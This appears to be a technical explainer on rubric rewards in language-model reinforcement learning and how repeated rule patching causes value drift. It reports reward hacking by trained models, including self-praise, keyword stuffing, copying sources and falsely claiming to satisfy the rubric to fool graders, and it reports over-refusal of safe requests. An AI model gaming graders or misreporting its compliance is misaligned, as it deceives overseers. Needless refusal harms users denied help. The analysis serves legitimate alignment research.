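# Rule accumulation and value drift in repeated rubric-reward training

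## Rubric rewards and what counts as drift

Developers first pretrain a large language model to continue text, then post-train it to shape how it answers people, including what it refuses, how long its answers are and which considerations it puts first. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Developers can score an answer to a mathematics problem by checking the result. Medical advice, essays and refusals have no answer key, so developers increasingly score them with a rubric, a list of weighted written criteria.

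A second model, the grader, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The model being trained is called the policy, the usual term in reinforcement learning for whatever is learning to act. Developers usually train the policy, look for failures, add or change criteria, and train again. Over several rounds, the policy's priorities can shift in ways that nobody chose, which is called value drift. How this happens depends on how the rubric is converted into a numerical reward and how training uses that reward.

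### From a guideline to a reward

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example guideline for requests that a model should firmly refuse, such as requests for criminal advice. The ideal answer briefly apologizes, states that the model cannot comply, and has no excess words. A grader can judge each of these three criteria separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls such criteria atomic. For each one, the grader answers "whether" rather than "how much".

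Suppose the developer weights the three criteria 3, 1 and 2, and the policy produces two answers. Answer A is an apology and a refusal, followed by three paragraphs on why the request is wrong. Answer B is the single sentence "I can't help with that."

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that it cannot comply | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains a short apology | 1 | 1 | 0 |
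| Has no excess words | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight:

R = (Σ w_k s_k) / (Σ w_k)

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Answer A scores (3 + 1 + 0) / 6 = 0.67 and Answer B scores (3 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 0.83. Each answer misses one criterion, so the weights determine which scores higher. If the developer swaps the weights on apology and brevity, the scores swap too, so the rubric's priorities depend on its weights as much as on its wording.

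Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and note that dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varies the formula by giving negative weights to some criteria that describe faults, so an answer that meets them loses points. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which produced their best results overall. The drawback is that a developer can't see the effective weights or set them exactly, because they are implicit in the grader's judgement.

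### What training does with the score

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares answers to the same prompt. The policy generates a group of answers (16 per prompt in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, 8 in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*), the grader scores each one, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely, so the effect of a score of 0.83 depends on the other scores in the group. Implementations commonly also divide the differences by the group's standard deviation, so that groups with a wide spread of scores do not dominate.

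With two more answers, the example has a group of four. Answer C meets all three criteria and scores 1. Answer D gives the criminal advice in one line and still scores 0.33 for brevity. Subtracting the group average of 0.71 leaves C at +0.29, B at +0.13, A at −0.04 and D at −0.38. Answer A refused, as the guideline demands, but training makes it slightly less likely because it scored below the average. If the group had contained only A and D, training would have made A more likely. A criterion that every answer in the group meets adds the same amount to each score, and the subtraction removes it, so a criterion affects the policy only when the answers differ on it.

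Most descriptions of the method include a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which lowers the training objective as the policy's answer probabilities move away from those of a reference model. The reference model is often the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. A coefficient, usually written β, sets how much the reward must increase to offset a given amount of movement.

The strength of the KL penalty and the reference it measures from vary between runs. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* reports training with no effective KL penalty. When DeepSeek trained its reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it periodically replaced the reference with the latest version of the policy, so the penalty measured distance from a recent version of the model rather than a fixed starting point.

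### Rule-Based Rewards and what followed

The OpenAI work behind the refusal example is an early case of written rules being used directly as a reward. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had already used a model to judge answers by written principles, but Mu and colleagues objected that a principle such as choosing the less harmful response leaves the definition of harm to the judging model. They broke their guidelines into small true-or-false propositions, such as that the answer contains an apology, contains judgemental language, or complies with some part of the request. A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions.

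The weights came from fitting. For each prompt the researchers generated four answers of known quality, typically one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one with the forbidden content, and searched for weights that put them in the right order. The fitting procedure penalised any pair in which the better answer failed to lead the worse by at least one point. The rule score then went on top of an existing reward model for helpfulness:

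total reward = helpfulness reward + Σ w_i φ_i

where φ_i is mostly the grader's probability for proposition i, with a few features that summarise groups of propositions. Nothing here divides by the total weight, so the size of the rule weights also decides how much the rules count against helpfulness.

In the human evaluation, the model trained with rule-based rewards avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and avoided needless refusal on 97.0% of safe requests. A model trained on human safety labels scored 100% and 84.7%. The combined score (F1) was 97.1 for rules and 91.7 for human labels, but a model trained with no safety data scored 95.8, so the rules added only 1.3 points over that baseline. According to the paper, moving the safety signal from people to language models can also magnify the biases those models already have.

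Rubric rewards have since spread well beyond safety. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates their rise to late 2024 and 2025, when researchers wanted to extend reinforcement learning to prompts without clearly checkable answers. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had a language model write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 40,000 medical and science prompts. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians, their best method scored up to a relative 31% higher than training on a grader's direct ratings. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a flagship model that ranks its own answers against several sets of rubrics, one of them meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without the quality they are supposed to measure. For tasks that are hard to verify, the developers of *DeepSeek-V4*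 (2026) replaced conventional reward models with rubric-guided data and used the model being trained as the grader. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, add GLM-5 and Qwen3 to the list, and note that companies often document these practices only in part. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (June 2026), which proposes a way to do without the grader, describes rubric-based reinforcement learning as increasingly the default recipe for open-ended tasks.

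### What counts as value drift

Value drift is a change in what a model prioritises that its developers did not decide on, measured against a fixed reference. A model's priorities show when an answer cannot meet every goal. For example, a model that at first apologises at length when it refuses a request, but refuses curtly after three rounds of training, now puts brevity above courtesy. The change is intended if the developers gave brevity more weight because users complained of lectures, and accepted some loss of warmth. It is drift if they added several rules against padding, each for its own reason, and did not notice that the model was becoming less courteous. The model may behave identically in both cases, so anyone applying the definition needs some record of what the developers decided.

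The fixed reference matters because a model compared only with its predecessor can change by a small, acceptable amount each round and still end up far from where it started.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, use "drift" more broadly, for any shift in a model's expressed values over training, intended or not. They put 550 questions on 11 contested topics to models at successive points in training, had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed, and measured drift as the change in each stance's probability between two points. When they fine-tuned one small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. On Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, that probability barely changed, while the probability of support rose by 0.15. The developer's intention has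 to be considered separately. The WildChat shift would be drift in the narrower sense if a developer had picked the dataset for its realistic prompts, with no thought of immigration, but not if the developer had wanted neutrality.

In the same experiments, standard preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, changed values little after that first fine-tuning, because the better and worse answers took nearly the same stances. Values did move when Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that differed in stance. By the same reasoning, a rubric should shift a value only if answers that differ on that value also tend to score differently, whether or not anyone intended them to.

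A single change can be part intended and part drift. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers mixed from two demographic groups, varying one group's share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. Among answers that matched either group's majority view, they measured how often the model sided with that group. Amplification is the group's share in the model's answers minus its share in the data, or the reverse if the group is in the minority. If 70% of the training answers came from one group and the model sided with it 85% of the time, the amplification would be 0.15. A developer who deliberately chose the 70% mixture intended only the 70%, so the other 15 points would be drift. When models answered directly on questions that the training data covered, all five training sequences tested amplified the imbalance. The sequences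 ending in GRPO amplified it least, and letting the model reason before answering largely removed the excess. The study used opinion data and no rubrics, so it shows that a gap between chosen and resulting values exists, but not how large it is under rubric rewards.

### Where drift can arise

The reward formula has three inputs, and drift can enter through each of them. The rule text provides the criteria and their weights, the grader provides the verdicts s_k, and the policy provides the answers. Mu and colleagues varied all three in their tests, though they were not studying drift.

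Replacing the fitted weights in the rule text with evenly spaced ones set by hand generally made the models refuse more safe requests, even though the propositions stayed the same. In some cases, safety also improved. A separate test of the verdicts kept the propositions and changed the size of the grader. The largest grader judged propositions correctly 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%. As graders grew, safety stayed about constant and needless refusals fell. With small graders, the policy seems to have learned mainly to refuse. The balance between caution and helpfulness changed even though nobody had rewritten the guideline.

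Verdicts can also change when the grader stays the same size. Shan and Shao argue that a criterion such as factual accuracy changes meaning once the policy is mostly right, because the grader is then applying it to different answers. They add that a grader that keeps learning may apply the same wording differently. They present this as a synthesis of the literature, and their proposed measure of it has not yet been tested.

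Mu and colleagues kept the rules and grader fixed and changed the policy by varying the proportion of training requests that called for refusal. They found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. The policy can also drift without such a change because, according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training optimises it to pass the rubric as the grader applies it rather than to meet the goal behind the rubric.

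Keeping the three apart helps a developer find a cause, but they can overlap in real systems. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the grader and the policy are one network. In *Kimi K2*, the model's critic keeps updating along with the policy during training. Both reports present this as an advantage because the grader improves along with the model it grades, but a change in the policy can then also change the verdicts.

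### The training cycle

In each round, the developers train the model against the current rubric, search the new model's behaviour for failures, and write a patch, which is a rule added or changed in response to a failure they have seen. The next round uses the patched rubric. Language models can do part of this work. The system in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) turns failure reports into new criteria, and the method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) extracts new criteria during a training run. Each patch addresses the failure that prompted it, and no step requires anyone to check the balance of the rubric as a whole.

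Mu and colleagues describe one such cycle, in which they patched the data instead of adding a rule. After the first run, their comparison model, trained on human safety labels, scored perfectly on safety but refused every safe request in the evaluation set. The researchers traced the fault to their labelling instructions, which had not said how often a safe request should come with an example of a bad refusal. Only a third of those requests had one, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers inserted refusals from a list of about 50 as bad examples and trained again.

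The second model no longer refused everything, but in the human evaluation it avoided needless refusal on 84.7% of safe requests, compared with 98.1% for the model without safety data. The patch fixed the failure that had prompted it but left a milder tendency towards caution. Refusing every request is an obvious fault, but if the first run had produced only this milder tendency, the researchers might have had no reason to look for a problem.

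## How rules are added after observed failures

When OpenAI's researchers found that their model refused everything, they changed the training data to fix the problem. Developers can also change the rubric. They then have to decide what evidence justifies a new rule, who writes it, how much weight it gets and whether to remove any old rules. Published methods differ on all of these decisions, which affect which priorities the rubric still protects.

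### Patching by hand

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule added between training stages. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on open-ended tasks such as creative writing and empathetic conversation, using more than 10,000 rubrics. In the first stages, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, so its reward rose without any real improvement. The researchers collected answers with abnormally high rewards, sorted them into recurring patterns, and wrote a rule against two of these patterns: praising the user's question in the opening sentence, and praising the answer itself.

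Under this rule, a grader checks whether the first sentence, read alone, compliments the question. "This is a great question" counts, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" does not. The grader then searches the rest of the answer, including notes and bold labels, for favourable remarks about the answer itself. An answer with either feature scores zero, whatever its other merits. The researchers kept the rule in every later stage.

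Huang and colleagues report that the rule made training more stable and let them continue it for longer, because it reduced the sudden jumps in reward that had made earlier runs useless. They give no figures for this and no comparison run without the rule. The finished model averaged 5.2 points higher than the original across seven benchmarks, but scored 1.85 points lower on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as word limits. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested the released model separately and also found gains on several open-ended benchmarks and drops on IFEval and a similar test, IFBench.

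The mix of rubrics is a more likely cause of those drops than the veto, since no evidence links them to the veto. When Huang and colleagues trained only on creativity and empathy rubrics, the IFEval score fell by 5.9 points. When they trained only on instruction-following rubrics, the score on a test of emotional intelligence fell by 2.2 points.

A rule that looks for particular phrases covers only the wording its writers have seen. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on rubric rewards increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user had requested. These claims resemble self-praise, but a ban on compliments might not catch them. To measure how much the claims had raised scores, the researchers had a grader rescore the suspect answers, with instructions to quote supporting text and not to reward a claim alone. They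 identified the suspect answers by matching keywords and phrases, so this check could also miss claims in unfamiliar wording.

### Automated patching

Reading answers by hand is slow, so several groups have language models write new rules during training. OnlineRubrics, the method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, derives rules from pairs of answers. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write long, cited research reports and generates new rules from its answers at each step. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory of past failures and edits.

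| Source | What prompts a new rule | Who writes it | Weight | What the method removes | What stays throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Abnormally high rewards | The researchers | Veto | Nothing reported | The veto, once added |
| *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* | A difference between two answers | o3-mini | Positive whole number | Duplicates | The original rubric |
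| Shao and colleagues | Strengths and faults in a group of answers | GPT-4.1 | Positive or negative | Rules that do not separate current answers | Rules written from web searches before training |
| Wu and colleagues | A report on the batch, plus past records | GPT-5.1 | Any, within a budget | Useless, harmful or redundant rules | "Anchor" rules |

OnlineRubrics adds rules based on differences between answers, and does not require a failure. For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers. Each pair has one answer from the current policy and one from either the original model or the previous step's policy. o3-mini turns differences that the rubric does not yet cover into new criteria, and about eight remain after duplicates are merged. The human-written rubrics average 10.4 criteria per prompt in the general dataset and 18.0 in the expert one, so the new rules make up roughly 43%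 and 31% of the combined lists.

It is unclear whether these rules accumulate. The published algorithm starts each step with an empty set of new criteria, but the paper's discussion describes rubrics that expand over time.

The method improved scores on rubrics not used in training, so the model was doing more than satisfying rules that o3-mini had invented. On held-out general prompts, scored only by human-written criteria, the best version reached 63.2, compared with 61.0 for training on the human rubrics alone. On expert prompts, the scores were 41.5 and 39.2.

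The paper also gives a formal reason for adding rules. Suppose the developer's true reward is a weighted sum of all the criteria that matter, and the rubric contains only some of them. The gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the model. The error in the gradient is then at most a constant c, which depends on the policy, times the total weight of the missing criteria:

error ≤ c × Σ |w_missing|

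Each missing criterion that the developer adds lowers this limit. The proof assumes, however, that every rule in the rubric belongs there and has its true weight. Without that assumption, the same derivation gives a second term for wrong weights:

error ≤ c × (Σ |w_missing| + Σ |w_rubric − w_true|)

Suppose the missing criteria have a total weight of 4, and a patch adds one whose true weight is 3. With the correct weight, the limit falls from 4c to c. If the rule writer gives it a weight of 7, the limit rises to 5c, because criteria with a weight of 1 are still missing and the new weight is wrong by 4. The limit is only a worst case, but it shows that a sensible rule can do harm if its weight is too large. In OnlineRubrics, o3-mini sets each rule's weight using its own estimate of the rule's importance. The added rules often favoured practicality, evidence and clear organisation beyond what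 the human rubrics required.

DR Tulu gives GPT-4.1 all the current answers to a prompt and has it write positive rules for their strengths and negative rules for their faults. For example, if a model raises its citation score by copying retrieved pages word for word, GPT-4.1 can write a negative rule against copying. The system removes any rule on which all the answers score the same, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of the answers' scores, and keeps only the top few.

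Training without these evolving rules lowered average performance on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. The comparison removed both rule writing and filtering, so it does not show what the filter contributes. Shao and colleagues also replaced both the rule writer and the grader with Qwen3-8B, the small model they had started from. After 1,000 steps the average gain was 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. The much weaker model thus gave most of the benefit, though benchmark averages do not show whether its rules reflected the same priorities.

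In AMARIS, one model diagnoses individual answers, and GPT-5.1 summarizes the diagnoses in a report on the batch. The system retrieves the previous four reports and searches its memory for similar failures and earlier edits. GPT-5.1 then repairs an exploit, raises the standard, or leaves the rubric largely unchanged. It can create, reword, reweight, merge, split or delete rules, but it cannot change the text of the anchor rules.

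The update prompt calls for "a stronger penalty than last time" when an exploit has appeared before. It also caps total positive weight at 5 and total penalties at −5. Together, these instructions could shrink the penalties for other faults even though nobody has decided that those faults matter less. Suppose five penalties of −1 use up the penalty budget. If one exploit returns twice and its penalty grows to −2 and then −3, the other four must share the remaining −2, an average of −0.5 each. This is an inference from the prompt, since Wu and colleagues do not report how penalties for recurring exploits changed.

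The memory can also prevent a crude patch. In one case study, a user who had missed a dose of amoxicillin asked whether to double the next one, and the model refused to advise. The refusal met the criteria for avoiding harm, not changing doses, recommending a pharmacist and using cautious language, which together were worth 3.25 of 4.00 points. The obvious patch would have been a general penalty for refusing, but the memory contained a record of an earlier one that had reduced refusals and later led to overly direct answers on high-risk dosing questions.

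GPT-5.1 wrote a narrower patch instead. It cut the weight on recommending a professional from 0.75 to 0.40 and the weight on cautious language from 0.50 to 0.25. It added a reward of 0.90 for standard guidance with warning signs and a penalty of 0.75 for refusing a harmless question without offering next steps. If the refusal still met the same four criteria, it would now score 1.90 out of 4.30. In the case study, the earlier, broader penalty fixed one failure but moved the model too far the other way, though the study includes no measurement of the change.

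### What memory changes

Wu and colleagues compared four ways of handling the rubric, using the same starting model, training data and training budget for each. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions, and WritingBench tests writing.

| Rubric used in training | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rubric, frozen | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 |
| Updated without memory | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
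| Final AMARIS rubric, frozen from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
| Updated with memory | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 |

Updating the rubric without memory barely helped. Most of the gain came from AMARIS's final rules, since training with its final rubric fixed from the start worked almost as well as updating the rubric throughout. In a separate ablation, recent reports alone raised the GPQA-Diamond score from 39.2 to 40.1, memory searches alone to 39.8, and the two together to 41.1.

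The smaller differences may be noise. When Wu and colleagues evaluated the same trained model five times, its scores on these three benchmarks had standard deviations of about one point. Those repeated evaluations also don't measure the variation between training runs.

They also counted short-term reversals, in which the system deleted, merged or substantially reweighted a rule in the opposite direction within eight steps of an earlier change. Across three training runs of 400 updates each, in science, medicine and instruction following, there were 118 reversals without memory (about one every 10 updates) and 75 with it (about one every 16), a fall of 36%. The reduction was similar in each domain.

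Each reversal means the model trained for a few steps on a preference that the system then undid. Memory made reversals less common but did not stop them. The count leaves out slower swings, such as a penalty that grows over 50 steps and shrinks over the next 50. It also covers only rubric changes within a single run, so it does not show whether the model's behaviour swung back and forth, or whether reversals also happen between rounds.

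### Rules follow the failures that someone notices

A developer may care equally about two values and still write several rules for one and none for the other. Suppose a model violates the first value in 5% of its answers and the second in 0.1%. Someone who reads 200 answers can expect to see ten violations of the first value, but has only an 18% chance of seeing any of the second. If the model is already courteous, the developer sees no failure that would prompt a rule about courtesy, so nothing in the rubric protects courtesy if later rules reward brevity.

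The search method also biases which faults are found. Huang and colleagues looked at abnormally high rewards. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) compare the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a reference answer by GPT-4.1, and patch the rubric if the high score seems to come from an exploit. Both methods focus on where exploits are most likely to affect training, so they are less likely to find a fault that spreads through answers with ordinary scores.

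AMARIS gives some indication of how much the search instructions matter. Its researchers sorted 334 repair updates by the main problem behind each one:

| Main problem | Updates |
|---|---|
| Excessive length | 78 |
| Superficial formatting | 71 |
| Needless refusal | 63 |
| Claims without evidence | 52 |
| Flattery or excessive agreement | 37 |
| Keyword stuffing | 33 |

The prompt for diagnosing individual answers lists all six of these problems except claims without evidence. The five it lists account for 282 of the 334 updates, or 84%. They are well-known faults of language models, so the prompt may simply describe problems the answers really had. Unsafe compliance, the opposite of needless refusal, is not among the six. It may have been rare in this training data, or the diagnosing model may have been less likely to report it.

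The effects of omitting a failure from a rubric have been easier to demonstrate. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that even with a strong grader, a trained model could win on the rubric but lose when similar judges compared answers without a rubric. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised wordiness, irrelevance and factual errors. That this leads to value drift is still an inference, because none of these studies compares a patched rubric with an independent statement of what its developers value.

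### When a satisfied rule disappears

Developers have good reasons to remove rules. Li and colleagues argue that when a method only adds them, grading becomes less accurate and rules start to conflict. They include DR Tulu in this criticism, although it limits how many evolving rules it keeps. Their own method can close a loophole without lengthening the list by rewriting the exploited rule, and it can also add a veto.

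Removing a rule that every answer satisfies doesn't affect training at that step, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group of answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for dropping any rule that all the answers pass or all of them fail. The removal does harm later if the behaviour the rule was meant to prevent returns.

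Suppose a rule against copying sources carries a penalty of 0.5, and eight answers are equally good except that one copies a page word for word and gains 0.2 for citation accuracy. With the penalty, that answer scores 0.26 below the group average, and training makes copying less likely. If the system has already dropped the penalty, the same answer scores 0.18 above the average, and training makes copying more likely. The rule writer can restore the penalty only if it detects the copying again.

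A filter can also drop a rule before the model has fully learned it. Yu and colleagues sample eight answers per question. If the model breaks a rule in 5% of its answers, there is a 66% chance that all eight follow it and the rule looks mastered. Ranking the remaining rules by standard deviation adds to the problem. For a pass-or-fail rule, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that pass. It is 0.50 when half the answers fail and 0.33 when one in eight fails. If space is limited, this ranking can exclude a rule against a rare but serious fault and keep one against a common but trivial fault.

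Answers may also pass a rule because the model has learned to fool the grader. In one training run in *OPD Before RL*, the model claimed to have satisfied the rubric. Late in that run, all eight answers received full credit in 41.2% of prompt groups. The paper does not report how many of those groups received full credit because of false claims. A filter based only on the grader's verdicts could not distinguish rules the model has mastered from rules on which it fools the grader, and would delete both.

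Permanent rules limit the damage, and values protected only by temporary rules are the most exposed. OnlineRubrics keeps the human-written rubric, DR Tulu keeps its search-based rules, and AMARIS keeps its anchors. Yu and colleagues filter even the initial rubric, but they keep the reward for a correct final answer.

Wu and colleagues measured how the temporary rules changed. The table gives the average number of these rules in use during the first and last fifths of training, based on a hand-sorted sample of 50 updates from each fifth.

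| Type of rule | First fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 5.95 | 3.85 |
| Safety | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| Bonuses for optional qualities | 1.05 | 6.55 |
| All temporary rules | 20.10 | 22.75 |

Safety rules fell from 20% of the list to 10%, while bonuses rose from 5% to 29%. Wu and colleagues interpret this as progress from basic compliance to higher quality. The shift could also weaken the model's caution, but they did not test for that, and their table leaves out the anchor rules and all the weights.

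One exploit in the same data, keyword stuffing, did come back. It was the main problem in 12 repair updates in the first fifth of training, 4 in the third fifth, 6 in the fourth and 5 in the last. Over the second half of training, the number of rules against exploits fell from 3.80 to 2.05. This pattern is consistent with a relapse after rules were deleted, but the numbers are small, and the researchers did not trace the return to any deleted rule. Establishing the cause would require a paired test with and without the deletion.

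AMARIS sometimes keeps a mastered rule at a lower weight instead. Once the model could reliably write exactly three short bullet points on request, the system cut the weight of that format rule from 1.00 to 0.25 and added two content rules worth 0.75 each. The format rule has no effect while every answer meets it, but still counts against an answer that breaks it. On its own, it would be too weak to stop the model from breaking the format to satisfy a new content rule, but a broader rule worth 1.00 also covered the format.

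## How a new rule changes the weight of the old ones

AMARIS deliberately cut the weight of its format rule. A rule can also lose relative weight without anyone editing it, because each new rule adds to the total weight and so reduces the share held by each existing rule.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose a rubric for medical answers has ten rules of equal weight, and one of them asks for a concise answer. Conciseness then makes up 10% of the reward. Over several rounds, the developers notice that the model leaves things out, so they add five rules of the same weight, each rewarding the mention of something such as side effects or when to see a doctor. The rubric now has fifteen rules, and conciseness makes up only about 6.7% of the reward, even though the developers never decided to lower its share.

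Suppose two answers do equally well on the other nine original rules, but one is concise and makes none of the five mentions, while the other is too long and makes all five. Under the original rubric, the concise answer leads by 0.10. Under the patched rubric, the long answer leads by 5/15 − 1/15 = 4/15, or about 0.27. One mention makes up for the points lost by being too long, and each further mention adds 1/15 to the long answer's lead.

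Adding up the points without dividing by the total weight, as Mu and colleagues did, does not avoid the problem. Conciseness keeps its one point, but the long answer still leads by four. Raising the weight of conciseness from 1 to 1.56 would restore its old 10% share of the reward, but the five mentions would still be worth 5 points together. For the concise answer to win, conciseness would need a weight above 5, or more than 26% of the reward. The developers may not want that, since some of the mentions could matter more than brevity. But the patched rubric sets this trade-off whether or not they discuss it.

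*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes the same problem in rubrics used for evaluation. When all criteria have equal weight, several minor ones can together outweigh an essential one. In one of the paper's case studies, a factually worse answer scores higher than a better one because it earns points for style.

### Why weight is not influence

Because GRPO learns only from differences within a group of answers, a rule's influence depends on how often the answers differ on it as well as on its weight. With the weights scaled to sum to 1, the variance of the reward, a measure of its spread, divides exactly among the rules:

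influence of rule k = w_k Cov(s_k, R) / Var(R)

Cov(s_k, R) is the covariance between the verdict on rule k and the total reward. It is positive if answers that meet the rule tend to score higher overall, and negative if they tend to score lower. The influences of all the rules sum to 1.

When the verdicts are uncorrelated, each rule's influence is proportional to w_k² p_k(1 − p_k), where w_k is the rule's weight and p_k is the share of answers that meet it. If answers meet an old rule 95% of the time, p(1 − p) is 0.0475. If they meet a new rule half the time, it is 0.25, so the new rule has about 5.3 times the influence at the same weight. New rules will often have this advantage, because developers write them for things the model frequently gets wrong, while the model has already learned most of the old rules in earlier training.

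The table applies the formula to the medical rubric, assuming answers meet each old rule 95% of the time and each patch half the time. In the last row, the patches overlap, with a correlation of 0.6 between each pair. The final column gives the points lost by breaking the conciseness rule, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, because GRPO commonly divides by it.

| Rubric | Weight of conciseness | Influence of conciseness | Influence of the patches | Cost of breaking conciseness (standard deviations) |
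|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten old rules | 10% | 10% | none | 1.45 |
| Five uncorrelated patches added | 6.7% | 2.8% | 72% | 0.76 |
| Five overlapping patches added | 6.7% | 1.0% | 90% | 0.46 |

The patches have a third of the weight but most of the influence. They also increase the spread of scores, so the same lapse in conciseness produces a smaller correction. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards, where one had a much larger scale and accounted for about 91% of the total variance. That reward largely determined how much GRPO scaled down the other two, although the relative weights stayed the same.

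Low influence can be acceptable, because a rule regains influence if answers start to break it. In practice, though, weight and influence often differ. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that models either already met many important criteria or could not yet meet them, and that the criteria that distinguished the answers did not necessarily have the largest human-assigned weights. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), when a group of answers gave no training signal, it was almost always because every answer met every criterion.

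Criteria with equal weights can also differ in influence when graders give each one a continuous score instead of a pass or fail. If a grader scores answers with a citation 0.9 higher than answers without one, but warm answers only 0.3 higher than cold ones, the citation counts three times as much at equal weights. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this gap the reward gain, and show that a criterion's effective weight is its assigned weight times its gain. Graders judge clear criteria more decisively than ambiguous ones, so a patch that asks for a specific mention may count for more than an older rule about tone, even at the same weight.

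Making the gains equal did not help, though. When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale one grader's scores, the share of answer groups that the grader ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. One reason is that scaling up a criterion with a small gain also magnifies its noise. A large gain can also help when only the better answer meets the criterion.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, tested the difference between weight and influence during training. They had seen scores on conciseness criteria fall while the total rubric score rose, and found that the categories with the most criteria dominated the total. Giving each category equal weight lowered a small Qwen model's average win rate late in training by 2.65 points on a chat benchmark. According to their analysis, the categories with the widest spread of scores then dominated the total.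 When they rescaled the categories to the same spread before averaging them, the win rate was 5.05 points higher than with the ordinary rubric reward. Both figures come from one model on one benchmark, but they fit the formula, in which equal weights give equal influence only when the spreads and correlations are also equal.

### Overlapping rules

Developers often add several rules to fix related failures. For example, one rule may reward mentioning side effects and another may reward mentioning drug interactions. An answer that does one probably also does the other, so the two rules tend to give reward together. Each rule's covariance with the total reward then includes its covariance with the other rule.

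In the medical example, with each rule counted as one point, five uncorrelated patches have a combined variance of 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. At a correlation of 0.6, the pairs add another 3.0, for a total of 4.25. A single rule that answers meet half the time would need a weight of 4.1 to produce that much variance. With perfect overlap, the five patches would act as a single rule with a weight of 5. The policy is rewarded several times for one habit, even though each patch may look modest to the person who adds it.

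A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), five criteria meant to capture distinct qualities had correlations of 0.45 to 0.74 across 210 attempts, averaging about 0.60. The paper concludes that the rubric probably measures two or three underlying factors. It also finds that every criterion still contributed to the decision to accept or reject an answer, so a correlated rule is not necessarily redundant.

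Much of the overlap between rules comes from good answers doing well on all of them. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted an overall quality score to each answer, and this score explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts. This overlap mainly strengthens the reward for good answers. The risk of drift is greater when the rules reward the same narrow habit, such as listing precautions.

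Developers can correct for overlap by setting weights from the covariances, as *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes. If all the rules in the example had the same variance, this method would give each overlapping patch about 54% of the weight of an unrelated rule. The five patches would then contribute as much variance as five independent rules, instead of seventeen.

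*From Structure to Validity* (2026) tested this weighting with the criteria and verdicts held fixed, and found that it did not consistently improve rubric evaluation. It concludes that the design of the criteria matters more than how their scores are combined. The test covered the scoring of finished answers, not training. Because training applies the same imbalance at every step, a difference too small to matter in an evaluation could still shift a policy.

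### Conflicting rules

Dilution alone weakens a rule's effect but doesn't reverse it. In an idealised model of training, each answer's probability grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. The share of answers that meet a rule then changes at a rate equal to the covariance between meeting the rule and the reward. If verdicts on different rules are uncorrelated, this covariance is positive for any rule with a positive weight, so training still favours concise answers, for example, but more slowly.

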